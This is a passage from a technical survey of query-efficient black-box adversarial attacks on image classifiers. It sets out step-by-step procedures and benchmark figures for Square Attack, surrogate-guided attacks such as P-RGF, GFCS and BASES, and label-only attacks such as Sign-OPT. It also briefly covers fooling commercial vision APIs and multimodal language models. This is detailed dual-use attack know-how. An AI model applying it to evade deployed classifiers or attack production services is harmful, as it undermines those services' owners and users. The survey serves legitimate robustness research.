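Square Attack combines corners with SimBA's habit of trying a change and keeping it only if it helps. This kind of optimization, called random search, dates from the 1960s. What Andriushchenko and colleagues added was a good choice of changes to try. For an l-infinity bound, the attack runs as follows:

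1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colour channels by epsilon at random. Query the result.
2. Choose the side of a square. At first the square covers 5% of the picture, which works out to 67 × 67 pixels on Inception-v3.
3. Put the square at a random position.
4. For each colour channel, toss a coin and add either plus or minus 2 × epsilon to every pixel in the square. Then pull back any value that has moved more than epsilon from the original or left the range from 0 to 1.
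5. Query the new picture. If the margin between the true class and its nearest rival has fallen, keep the square, and otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the margin drops below zero or the budget runs out.

Adding twice epsilon moves a pixel from one side of the box to the other, and clipping keeps it within the bound. If a pixel's original value is 0.40 and a stripe has lowered it to 0.35, a plus square with an epsilon of 0.05 raises it to 0.45. If it was already at 0.45, the sum is 0.55 and clipping returns it to 0.45. Every query is therefore at a corner of the box, except for pixels that are nearly black or white.

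The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, by which time they are about 4 pixels wide. Each step takes one query. Squares may overlap, so a later one can correct an earlier mistake, which SimBA cannot do because it uses each direction only once. Squares can also go anywhere, while the parsimonious attack keeps its blocks on a fixed grid.

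Squares suit convolutional networks, which apply small filters to a picture. A filter is a grid of weights, say 3 × 3, that slides across the picture and at each position outputs the weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. A perturbation can shift that output by the largest possible amount only if it covers all nine pixels. If the attacker may change 16 pixels, a 4 × 4 square fully covers the filter at four positions, while a 2 × 8 strip covers it at none, and scattered pixels usually wouldn't either. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the nearest shape to it fully covers the filter at the most positions. The proof concerns only the largest possible change in the first layer, so it gives a reason to use squares but doesn't show that they are best for a whole network.

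Using a single sign per channel also helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, a regularity that Bandits uses when it measures tiles. If the slope is the same across a square of 50 × 50 pixels, then 2,500 changes with one sign all push the loss the same way. With independent random signs, most of them cancel, and the net push equals that of about √2,500, or 50, changes. However, a square with one sign cannot detect a checkerboard gradient, because its effects cancel exactly. For this reason, the convergence proof by Andriushchenko and colleagues covers a variant with independent signs, which is slower in practice.

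### What each ingredient contributes

To separate the effects of the attack's ingredients, Andriushchenko and colleagues removed one or more at a time and attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an epsilon of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on every image, so their mean query counts are directly comparable.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
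|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered at random | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the scattered pixels into a square accounts for most of the fall in the mean number of queries from 401 to 73. That change alone cuts the mean to 153, while using a single sign per channel cuts it only to 339. Squares do a little better than rectangles of the same average area (73 against 93), so keeping the pixels contiguous matters more than making the shape exactly square.

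With scattered changes, the stripes cut the median number of queries from 132 to 48 but left the mean unchanged. They reduce the queries needed for easy images but do little for hard ones, which dominate the mean.

The crudest version, with scattered pixels and a random start, needed a mean of 393 queries, against 727 for Bandits on the same network. Much of the advantage over gradient estimation therefore comes from searching the corners of the allowed region and accepting only improvements. The full attack averaged 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2 across ten runs with different random seeds. Its mean stayed below 140 when the starting squares covered anywhere from 1.25% to 40% of the image.

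### The ImageNet comparison

Andriushchenko and colleagues then compared the attack with its rivals on three networks, again with 1,000 images, an epsilon of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The attacks were untargeted, and each attack's query count covers only the images on which it succeeded.

| Attack | Inception-v3: failure rate | Inception-v3: mean | Inception-v3: median | ResNet-50: mean | ResNet-50: median | VGG-16: mean | VGG-16: median |
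|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 727 | 136 | 394 | 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | – | – | – | – |
| Evolution strategy, continuous | 0.8% | 630 | 259 | 270 | 143 | 219 | 107 |
| Evolution strategy, discrete | 2.3% | 424 | 20 | 417 | 20 | 211 | 2 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 129 | 39 | 95 | 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 73 | 11 | 31 | 1 |

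The two evolution strategies keep a population of tiled patterns and breed new ones from the best. The discrete version has a slightly lower median query count than Square Attack on Inception-v3, but more than twice the mean. Square Attack has the lowest mean on all three networks, even though it fails least often.

Some rows are not directly comparable. Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the parsimonious and evolution-strategy figures from the original papers, and the parsimonious figures come from 10,000 images and a different copy of Inception-v3. They ran Bandits after fixing its code, which had used wrongly scaled inputs to choose test images. The fix lowered its mean query count on Inception-v3 to 957, from the 1,117 reported in its paper. None of these differences is large enough to explain the gap between 957 and 197.

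The median of 1 on VGG-16 means that at least half of the successful attacks ended with the first query. That query is the striped picture, which the attacker draws before learning anything from the model. Since the attack succeeded on practically every picture, random stripes alone fool this network on about half of the photographs it would otherwise classify correctly, and the query only confirms that they did. The stripes are a prior in the sense used earlier, because the attacker chooses them on the assumption that convolutional networks are unusually sensitive to fine, regular patterns.

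The low query counts depend on a large epsilon. A change of 0.05, or 13 grey levels, is visible. When Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced epsilon to 4 grey levels, which makes the perturbation imperceptible, the median number of queries on VGG-16 rose from 1 to 115 and the mean from 31 to 424. On Inception-v3, the mean rose from 197 to 1,013 and the failure rate from 0.3% to 5.4%.

Targeted attacks also need far more queries than untargeted ones. On Inception-v3, with an epsilon of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries, Square Attack needed a mean of 4,584 queries and a median of 2,859. The mean was 7,184 for the parsimonious attack, 8,814 for SignHunter and 25,341 for Bandits.

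### The l2 bound

An l2 bound removes much of the advantage, because an attacker at the bound can only add to the perturbation in one place by reducing it in another. The l2 version of Square Attack picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed allowance in the other. The added pattern has two peaks of opposite sign that fade outwards, because successful l2 perturbations tend to concentrate on a few areas.

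With an l2 bound of 5, the attack needed a mean of 1,100 queries and a median of 385 on Inception-v3, compared with a mean of 197 and a median of 24 under the l-infinity bound. The mean under the l2 bound was 616 on ResNet-50 and 377 on VGG-16. The l2 bound is tighter, since a corner of the l-infinity box is more than five times as far from the original picture, in l2 distance, as the l2 bound allows.

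Bandits needed a mean of 1,486 queries on Inception-v3 and 939 on ResNet-50. SimBA-DCT's mean on ResNet-50 was 582, lower than Square Attack's, but as on Inception-v3 it failed far more often (on 12.7% of pictures against 0.7%). Its perturbation grows with every accepted step, and once the norm reaches 5 it cannot undo an earlier step. On the pictures that Square Attack, SimBA-DCT and Bandits all solved, Square Attack needed about half as many queries as SimBA-DCT on every network. The one comparison Square Attack lost was the targeted l2 test, where it failed on 33.5% of pictures with 60,000 queries allowed, against 24.5% for Bandits.

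### Attacks without slopes and defences that hide them

Some defences make a model's scores flat or erratic around each picture, which misleads any attack that relies on local slopes, including white-box attacks. This affects Square Attack much less, because it compares scores between pictures that differ by large changes. Query counts do not measure this advantage of random search.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a defence that averages a network's outputs over many randomly shifted copies of the input. On ImageNet, with an epsilon of 8 grey levels, the defended network classified 76.1% of pictures correctly under a white-box attack but only 0.4% under Square Attack.

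### Choosing a class to push towards

By 2026, attackers were still refining the choice of score to minimize. Square Attack normally uses the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class. SimBA considers only the true class, and some users run Square Attack with cross-entropy loss, which also depends only on the true class's probability. Such attacks lower the true class's score without favouring any particular replacement. One accepted change may raise the score for "spaniel" and the next the score for "teapot", so that neither overtakes the true class. Tariolle and Yger call this class drift.

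Opportunistic Target Selection, a remedy published in May 2026, takes a few lines of code. The attack runs untargeted for a short time, then switches to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class is in the lead. Switching after 5 steps worked as well as switching after 500. The choice of class matters, since SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 43% with no target to 14% with a random one.

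Tariolle and Yger attacked 100 ImageNet images on each of five networks, with an epsilon of 8 grey levels and 10,000 steps. On ResNet-50, the method raised the success rate of SimBA from 43% to 70% and that of Square Attack with cross-entropy from 81% to 94%, but it did not improve the Bandits attack.

Square Attack in its usual form, with the margin loss, did not gain from Opportunistic Target Selection either. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 15,000 steps, it succeeded on 98.7% of pictures with or without the method, and the mean number of steps was slightly lower without it (1,453 against 1,583). The margin is already computed against the leading rival class at every query, so fixing that class in advance adds no information. Opportunistic Target Selection brings weaker attacks closer to the 2020 version of Square Attack but does not improve on it.

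Its figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020. The usual Square Attack took a median of 366 steps in these tests, while Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported a median of 213 on ResNet-50 under a bound half as large. An attack should need fewer steps under a looser bound, so the two ResNet-50 networks, or the images and schedules used with them, must have differed in difficulty.

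The 2026 tests also included ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It divides the picture into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding small filters over it, so the argument from filters is no reason to expect squares to work on it. Square Attack with cross-entropy still succeeded on all 100 pictures within the budget, although Tariolle and Yger rank ViT-B/16 as one of the two hardest of the five networks.

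## Using surrogate models to save queries

Square Attack starts with stripes, based on a guess about convolutional networks in general. An attacker who has a similar network can make a more specific guess by computing its gradient at the image he wants to attack. How many queries this saves depends on how closely the surrogate and the target agree.

### Transfer without queries

The simplest method is to build the adversarial example on the surrogate and send it to the target once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried this on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples built on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time, but targeted examples made the second network return the chosen label at most 4% of the time.

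An untargeted example only has to leave the region that the target model classifies correctly, while a targeted one has to land in the region of one class out of 1,000. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave to pictures near one photograph. The border of the correct region was in nearly the same place for all five, but the labels further out differed, even among three ResNets that varied only in depth.

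They then built each example on four networks at once and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network returned the chosen label for 38% to 46% of the pictures when it was a ResNet, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. Untargeted examples built the same way fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time. A picture that fools four networks probably depends less on features specific to any one of them.

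These attacks changed the images a lot. The root mean square change was about 23 grey levels for examples built on one network and about 30 for targeted examples built on four. By comparison, an l-infinity bound of 0.05 allows at most 13. Examples changed by less than 2 grey levels fooled the network they were built on but transferred poorly.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, with cosines close to 0. But in a space of 268,203 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.002 with the true gradient, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.02 is ten times better than a random guess.

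### P-RGF: tilting random directions

An attack that exploits such weak agreement came from Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*. P-RGF, for prior-guided random gradient-free method, measures slopes along random directions, much as NES does, but tilts every direction towards the surrogate's gradient:

uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ

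Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one, and rᵢ is a random direction of length one perpendicular to v. The attacker averages the estimates from q such directions.

If λ is 0, the attacker ignores the surrogate. If λ is 1, every direction equals v, so the attacker learns nothing from the queries about any other direction.

The best λ depends on α, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Cheng and colleagues derive it exactly, with D as the number of values in the picture:

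- λ = 0 if α² ≤ 1 / (D + 2q − 2)
- λ = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1) / (D + 2q − 2)
- in between, λ = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1)

For Inception-v3 with 50 directions per step, the two limits are cosines of about 0.0019 and 0.019. Above the upper limit, the attacker skips the 50 queries and steps along v. This is reasonable because an estimate from 50 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.014.

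The formula also handles a surrogate that is wrong. If the cosine is negative, the attacker reverses v, which makes it just as useful as a gradient that pointed the right way. If the surrogate is no better than a random direction, λ drops to 0 and the attack uses only random directions. The only wasted queries are those used to test the surrogate. Measuring the slope along v takes one extra query, and estimating the length of the target's gradient takes ten queries in random directions, repeated only every tenth step.

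In untargeted tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the tilt cut the mean number of queries from 1,309 to 745 on Inception-v3, from 749 to 331 on VGG-16 and from 673 to 265 on ResNet-50. Success rates changed by no more than half a percentage point. A constant λ of 0.5 saved only 5% to 15% of queries, because the surrogate's gradient is more useful at the start of an attack than later. The l2 bound was √(0.001 · D), or 16.4 on Inception-v3, more than three times the bound of 5 in the Square Attack tests, so the query counts from the two sets of tests are not directly comparable.

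Cheng and colleagues also attacked Inception-v3 behind defences that clean up or scramble the input. The surrogate raised the success rate from 19.5% to 60.4% against a defence that transforms each picture at random, but only from 50.3% to 51.4% against a denoising network.

### Training the attacker in advance

In *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict gradients from pictures, instead of using the gradient of a single surrogate. They computed the gradients of several classifiers on 10,000 pictures, then used meta-learning, with each classifier as a task, to train the network to adapt to a new classifier from a few examples.

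When attacking a new classifier, the attacker measures real slopes only every few steps. He retrains the predictor on each set of measurements and relies on its predictions until the next. On tiny-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 classes, the meta attack measured the slopes for 500 pixel values every third step, using 1,000 queries each time. Against VGG19, it needed an average of 3,278 queries, compared with 8,904 for AutoZOOM and 27,827 for ZOO.

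Du and colleagues also tested their attack with an untrained predictor and found that advance training saved about 30% of the queries on average across three datasets. Most of the gap to ZOO therefore seems to come from reusing each measurement over several steps. The predictor was also weak at targeted attacks, where it succeeded on 54% of pictures against AutoZOOM's 87%, though it used about a fifth as many queries.

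Other attacks use surrogates to prepare a starting point. *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning* (Fu, Sun and Wang, 2022) trains one perturbation on surrogates for a single target class and uses it as the start for every picture. On a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 600 queries, this attack succeeded 96% of the time with a mean of 130 queries, compared with 88% and 240 queries from a random start. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two further designs. CGAttack uses surrogates to learn a model of which perturbations tend to work, and adjusts part of that model using queries. DifAttack trains an autoencoder to separate the adversarial part of a picture from its visible content, then searches only the adversarial part.

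### GFCS: trying the surrogate's gradient first

P-RGF uses most of its queries to measure slopes. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, used them to test full steps, as SimBA does. Their attack is GFCS, for Gradient First, Coimage Second:

1. Look up the two classes that the target currently scores highest. On a surrogate, compute the gradient of the margin between them at the current picture.
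2. Move the picture a distance of 2 along that gradient, pull it back inside the l2 bound and query. Keep the step if the target's margin has moved the right way. Otherwise try the opposite direction.
3. If both fail, do the same with the next surrogate, if there is one.
4. If every surrogate's gradient fails, give each of a surrogate's class scores a random weight between −1 and 1 and step along the gradient of the weighted sum. Repeat with new weights until a step helps, then return to the first step.

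The random directions in step 4 work much better than random pixels. Close to any given picture, a network with 1,000 class scores responds to at most 1,000 independent directions out of the 268,203, a set called the coimage. If the target responds to roughly the same directions as the surrogate, the attacker has only 1,000 dimensions to search.

Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 pictures per network, with a budget of 10,000 queries, the same l2 bound as Cheng and colleagues, and ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. SimBA-ODS, an older attack, uses only the directions of step 4. These are the median queries, with success rates in brackets:

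| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, original settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| P-RGF, retuned | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) |
| SimBA-ODS, steps of 0.2 | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) |
| SimBA-ODS, steps of 2 | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |

Longer steps alone cut the median number of queries SimBA-ODS needed on VGG-16 from 117 to 15, and trying the surrogate's gradient first then cut it to 6. Earlier attacks had equally good surrogates but relied on them too little.

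The gradient is not enough by itself. Without step 4, the attack succeeded on only 58.6% of pictures on VGG-16, 75.9% on ResNet-50 and 38.3% on Inception-v3. With four surrogates, the gradient alone reached 80.2% on Inception-v3, and the full attack's median number of queries on that model fell from 18 to 9.

Targeted attacks rely more on the fallback. Even with four surrogates, more than half of the 1,000 pictures in the targeted test needed step 4 at some point. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) later tested GFCS with 20 surrogates, an l-infinity bound of 16 grey levels and at most 500 queries. GFCS's targeted attacks succeeded on 89% to 95% of pictures, depending on the network, and took 76 to 101 queries on average. Its untargeted attacks averaged 14 to 16 queries.

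### BASES: searching over the surrogates' weights

GFCS consults one surrogate per query. The attack by Cai and colleagues, BASES, uses all of them for every query and searches over how much each one counts. The attacker gives surrogate i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and runs an ordinary white-box attack on the weighted sum

w₁L₁(x) + w₂L₂(x) + … + w_N L_N(x)

where Lᵢ is surrogate i's loss. The result is a finished adversarial example for the ensemble. He sends it to the target, and if it fails, he raises one weight slightly, builds a new example, lowers the same weight, builds another, queries both and keeps the better one. Then he moves on to the next weight. With 20 surrogates he searches 20 dimensions, against 1,000 for the fallback in GFCS.

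The first query, with equal weights, is a pure transfer attack. With 20 surrogates, it produced the chosen label for 54% of 100 pictures on VGG-19, and the success rate rose to 96% after 50 queries. The attack reached 100% on DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 with the same number of surrogates, and 98% on DenseNet-121 with ten. With only four, all three networks were hard to fool, although the success rate rose quickly with more queries.

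In the main comparison, on 1,000 pictures with the same bound of 16 grey levels, targeted attacks took:

| Attack | VGG-19: success | VGG-19: mean queries | DenseNet-121: success | DenseNet-121: mean queries | ResNeXt-50: success | ResNeXt-50: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 89.2% | 92 | 90.5% | 70 | 85.1% | 100 |
| GFCS | 89.1% | 101 | 95.2% | 76 | 92.9% | 86 |
| BASES | 95.9% | 3.0 | 99.4% | 1.8 | 99.7% | 1.8 |

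TREMBA trains a perturbation generator on surrogate models, then searches over the generator's inputs. Untargeted attacks with BASES averaged 1.2 queries on each network.

Query counts this low are due more to the surrogates than to the search. On DenseNet-121, the first query already succeeded for 75.5% of the pictures, so the search mattered only for the rest. Cai and colleagues ran Square Attack on the remaining pictures, starting from the same failed examples and allowing 500 queries each, and it solved only 33.9% of them. Square Attack moves away from the perturbations that fool many networks and has to search the whole picture again.

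### What the query count leaves out

BASES generates each query by running a white-box attack on the whole ensemble of surrogate models. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, that took nearly 2.4 seconds with four surrogates, 9.6 with ten and 18 with 20, so three queries with the full ensemble take almost a minute of computing. A Square Attack query needs only a few random choices. The attacker using BASES makes fewer queries by doing more work on his own machine, a trade that cryptanalysts also make when they precompute.

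Training surrogate models takes a lot of computation. Cai and colleagues avoided this by using 20 trained classifiers from Torchvision, a public library that then offered 56 for ImageNet. An attacker targeting a private medical classifier would have no such collection to draw on, and Cai and colleagues concede that finding a diverse ensemble may be a problem outside image classification. TREMBA needs even more preparation because it requires a trained generator for each target class. Cai and colleagues compared their method with it on only six ImageNet classes, because training 1,000 generators was not feasible.

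Reported query counts can leave out some of the queries an attack uses. LeBA, another attack in the GFCS comparison, keeps adjusting its surrogate to imitate the target. Lord and colleagues first ran it on 1,000 separate pictures to adjust the surrogate, then measured a median of 8 queries on VGG-16 over 2,000 test pictures. The median excludes the queries used on the first 1,000 pictures.

An attacker can also use extra computation to save queries without a surrogate. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), an actor network proposes perturbations and a critic network learns to predict how well they will work. The attacker updates the actor 120 times and the critic 40 times between queries. The owner of the target service can charge for queries or cap them, but cannot see or limit this computation.

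### Targets unlike the surrogates

Nearly all the low query counts above come from attacks on networks that had the same training photographs and the same 1,000 labels as the surrogates. Most of these networks were also convolutional. Cai and colleagues tested how well the examples transfer by saving the sequence of pictures that BASES built against VGG-19 and sending it, unchanged, to six other networks. The pictures fooled five of them almost every time. On the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L-16, the targeted success rate rose from 18% with the first picture to 63% with the last. BASES had used VGG-19's scores as feedback, so the test is better evidence about transfer than about how BASES would perform with feedback from the transformer itself.

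Later work on transfer found a similar gap. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), examples built on Inception-v3 fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 much less often than examples built on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3, with every method tested. Using a transformer as the surrogate does not guarantee good transfer, however. According to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examples often transfer weakly because they overfit the surrogate. Its method strengthens the parts of a perturbation that exploit what models have in common. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) alters the surrogate transformers before building any example, which adds more offline work.

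There is little evidence on how well surrogates work against adversarially trained networks, which are trained on adversarial examples to resist them. Lord and colleagues tested GFCS on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, and it beat the competing attacks there too. But that network had been trained only against attacks that take a single gradient step, and white-box attacks with many steps were already known to break it. The result doesn't show how well a surrogate would work against a network trained on these stronger attacks.

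When the target's label set is private, the attacker also cannot use a surrogate to compute gradients for classes that the surrogate lacks. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trained attacks against four ImageNet networks and tested them on classifiers for other datasets, changing each pixel by at most 10 grey levels. Under attack, a classifier for the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-100 kept an accuracy of 21.7%, while one for SVHN, a collection of house numbers in street photographs, kept 85.9%. This may be because house numbers look little like ImageNet photographs.

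Liu and colleagues sent their 2016 examples to Clarifai, a commercial service whose labels, data and models they did not know. Clarifai gave 76% of the targeted examples built on four networks labels unrelated to the picture, but it gave only 18% labels close to the intended one, compared with 2% for examples built on VGG-16 alone. Against Google's Cloud Vision service, BASES changed the top label on 91 of 100 pictures with a mean of 2.9 queries. This result can't be compared fairly with SimBA's on the same service, because SimBA had to remove all three top labels, while BASES could stop as soon as any other label came first, even a near-synonym.

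By 2026, the commercial targets included multimodal language models, which take pictures and answer in sentences, so attackers have no fixed list of classes to aim at. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attacks these models by pure transfer from three versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The attack had an average success rate of 81.4% and took about 245 seconds of computing per picture. With a single surrogate the rate fell to 60.0%, still higher than the 46.2% that an earlier attack, FOA-Attack, reached with three.

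## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Most of the attacks discussed so far depend on the target's scores. When a service returns only the predicted label, the attacker usually gets the same answer whether or not the last change helped. Query counts for attacks that use only the label, called decision-based attacks, have also fallen, but more slowly. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) describe a fall from about a million queries per ImageNet picture to tens of thousands and then a few thousand, which is roughly ten times as many as score-based attacks need.

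### Starting from the wrong side

When two queries return the same label, the difference between their outputs is zero, so an attack can't estimate a slope from them. Square Attack keeps changes that lower the margin, but it can't identify those changes from identical labels.

The label is informative only near the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. Attacks therefore usually start from an image on the other side of the boundary from the original. An untargeted attack finds one by adding noise to the original until the label changes. A targeted attack uses any image that the classifier already assigns to the target class.

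The attacker then finds the boundary by binary search. If the starting picture is at an l2 distance of 100 from the original, he queries the picture halfway between them. If the classifier misclassifies that picture too, he continues with the half nearer the original. Otherwise he continues with the other half. Ten queries locate a crossing to within 100/1,024, or about 0.1.

The attacker now has an adversarial example, but it usually looks nothing like the original. The rest of the attack moves it along the boundary towards the original. Small changes near the boundary can flip the label, so a query can show which side a change leads to.

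### A random walk and a rebuilt score

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge presented in 2018, does this by a random walk. The attacker makes a random change that keeps the picture at the same distance from the original, then moves the result slightly closer and queries it. If the classifier still misclassifies the result, he keeps it. Otherwise he tries another random change from the old picture, without using the rejected one to choose it. The figure of a million queries comes from this attack.

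Label-only NES, also from 2018, instead rebuilds the missing score. As described earlier, the attacker starts from a picture of the target class and sends many noisy copies of the current picture at each step. Ilyas and colleagues define the substitute score as

Ŝ(x) = (1/n) · Σ R(x + μδᵢ)

Here δᵢ is random noise with values between −1 and 1, μ is the size of the noise, and R scores the service's answer for one noisy copy. If the service returns a ranked list of k labels, R is k minus the target's rank, so it is larger when the target is nearer the top. If the service returns only the top label, Ŝ depends only on the share of copies that receive the target label. A picture deep inside the target region keeps its label in more of the noisy copies, so a higher Ŝ suggests that the picture is deeper inside the region.

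The attacker replaces the target's probability with Ŝ in the NES estimator, which multiplies the number of queries. If each of the 50 noisy pictures in one gradient estimate needed 100 copies to compute Ŝ, the estimate would take 5,000 queries instead of 50.

The attacker alternates between raising Ŝ and shrinking the box of allowed changes around the original, while keeping the target label in the model's output. If no step keeps the label, the attacker widens the box again and shrinks it more slowly from then on. This procedure needed a median of 2.7 million queries at an epsilon of 0.05.

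### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

Another way to get a number out of labels is to measure a distance. The OPT attack, by Minhao Cheng, Thong Le and colleagues (2019), gives every direction θ a value:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λ · θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀

Here x₀ is the original picture, y₀ is its correct label and f is the classifier. The value g(θ) is how far the attacker must move from x₀ in direction θ before the label changes, and the attacker looks for the direction that minimizes it. A small change in θ usually changes g(θ) only slightly, so g has slopes even though the labels have none. The attacker can estimate these slopes as in the score-based attacks, by comparing g(θ + εu) with g(θ) for a random u and a small ε. However, each value of g takes a binary search of tens of queries, and the attack needed about 20,000 queries per picture.

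*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of these searches. Suppose the boundary lies at a distance of 10 in the current direction. The attacker tilts the direction, moves a distance of 10 and sends one query. If the classifier gets the picture wrong, the boundary in the new direction is closer than 10, so the tilt helped. If the label is still correct, the boundary is farther away. The attacker learns only whether the distance rose or fell, not by how much.

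The attacker repeats this one-query test for 200 random tilts and adds the tilts up, each with a plus or minus sign according to its answer. The sum is a rough gradient of g, and he moves θ against it, using a line search to choose the step size. He then finds the new distance by binary search. Measuring the distance for all 200 tilts by binary search, at 20 queries each, would take 4,000 queries instead of 200.

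Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried using the same answers more carefully, by looking for a single vector that agrees with all 200 signs. This performed about the same as simple addition.

They compared label-only attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average l2 distance from the original after a fixed number of queries, with the share of pictures within a distance of 3 in brackets:

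| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 (0%) | 17.40 (16.6%) | 4.62 (41.6%) |
| OPT | 83.85 (2%) | 16.77 (14%) | 4.27 (34%) |
| Guessing Smart | 16.69 (12%) | 13.27 (12%) | 12.88 (12%) |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 (8%) | 2.99 (50%) | 1.21 (90%) |

Guessing Smart is a Boundary Attack that uses three priors to choose better random directions. One prior needs a surrogate model, so Cheng, Singh and colleagues tested the attack without it. With the other two, the attack had the best start of the four but then hardly improved.

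The white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, run on the same network, averaged 1.51 and brought 80% of the pictures within 3. With enough queries, an attacker who saw only labels therefore did slightly better than one who had the weights.

### From a distortion curve to a query count

The table has no column for the number of queries to success because a decision-based attack starts with an adversarial example and uses its queries to reduce the example's difference from the original input. Papers on these attacks therefore mostly report distortion, the size of that difference, at a given number of queries, often as a curve. To get a query count, the reader has to choose a perturbation bound and find where the curve drops below it.

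Cheng, Singh and colleagues report that Sign-OPT brought the median l2 distance on ResNet-50 below 3.0 in under 30,000 queries, so the median query count for an l2 bound of 3 is also under 30,000. The other attacks needed more than 200,000 queries to reach the same median distance. In the table, Sign-OPT's failure rate at this bound is 92% with a budget of 4,000 queries and 10% with 160,000.

A looser distance bound gives a much lower query count from the same run. Sign-OPT's average distance after 4,000 queries was 23, so with a bound of 23 it could count as an attack that takes roughly 4,000 queries. At the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, a distance of 23 spread evenly changes each value by about 15 grey levels, compared with 2 for a distance of 3.

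The conversion works with a median or a success rate but not with an average distance, because a few images with very large changes can keep the average above the bound long after most images are within it. When a paper reports distortion at only a few query budgets instead of a full curve, the conversion gives only a range.

### HopSkipJump: a gradient from labels

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright released in 2019, replaces the random walk with moves in an estimated direction. In each round, the attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search, estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary there, and moves in that direction to a new misclassified picture. The next binary search runs from that picture towards the original.

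To estimate the gradient, the attacker sends noisy copies of the boundary picture and averages the noise, with a plus sign for copies the classifier gets wrong and a minus sign for the rest. This is NES with labels in place of scores, and it works because small changes to a picture on the boundary can change its label. In the earlier example with two pixels and a gradient of (3, 1), the directions (1, −1) and (1, 1) both lead across the boundary, so both count as positive and average to (1, 0). NES recovered (3, 1) exactly from the same two directions. The label-based estimate still points roughly the right way, with a cosine of 0.95, but it is zero for the second pixel.

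The number of noisy copies HopSkipJump uses grows with the square root of the step number. If the first estimate takes 100 queries, the 25th takes 500. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found HopSkipJump about as efficient as their own attack, Sign-OPT, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at the start, but Sign-OPT ended with smaller changes to the image in some cases.

Many of these techniques are older than the research on adversarial examples. They were used against watermark detectors, which check pictures for a hidden mark. An attacker who can query the detector tries to remove the mark while changing the picture as little as possible. According to Maho and colleagues, the literature on this problem, which goes back to 1997, already included binary search to the boundary, gradient estimation at the boundary and search in a smaller space. They describe HopSkipJump as very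 similar to a watermark attack from 2006. Part of the early fall in query counts may therefore have come from rediscovering known methods.

Two attacks from 2020, QEBA and GeoDA, kept the gradient estimate but restricted the noise to smooth wave patterns, so there were fewer dimensions to measure. QEBA used a quarter of the patterns and GeoDA used 5,625. Restricting the space may rule out the closest adversarial example, but an attacker with few queries is unlikely to find it anyway.

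### RayS and SurFree: no gradient at all

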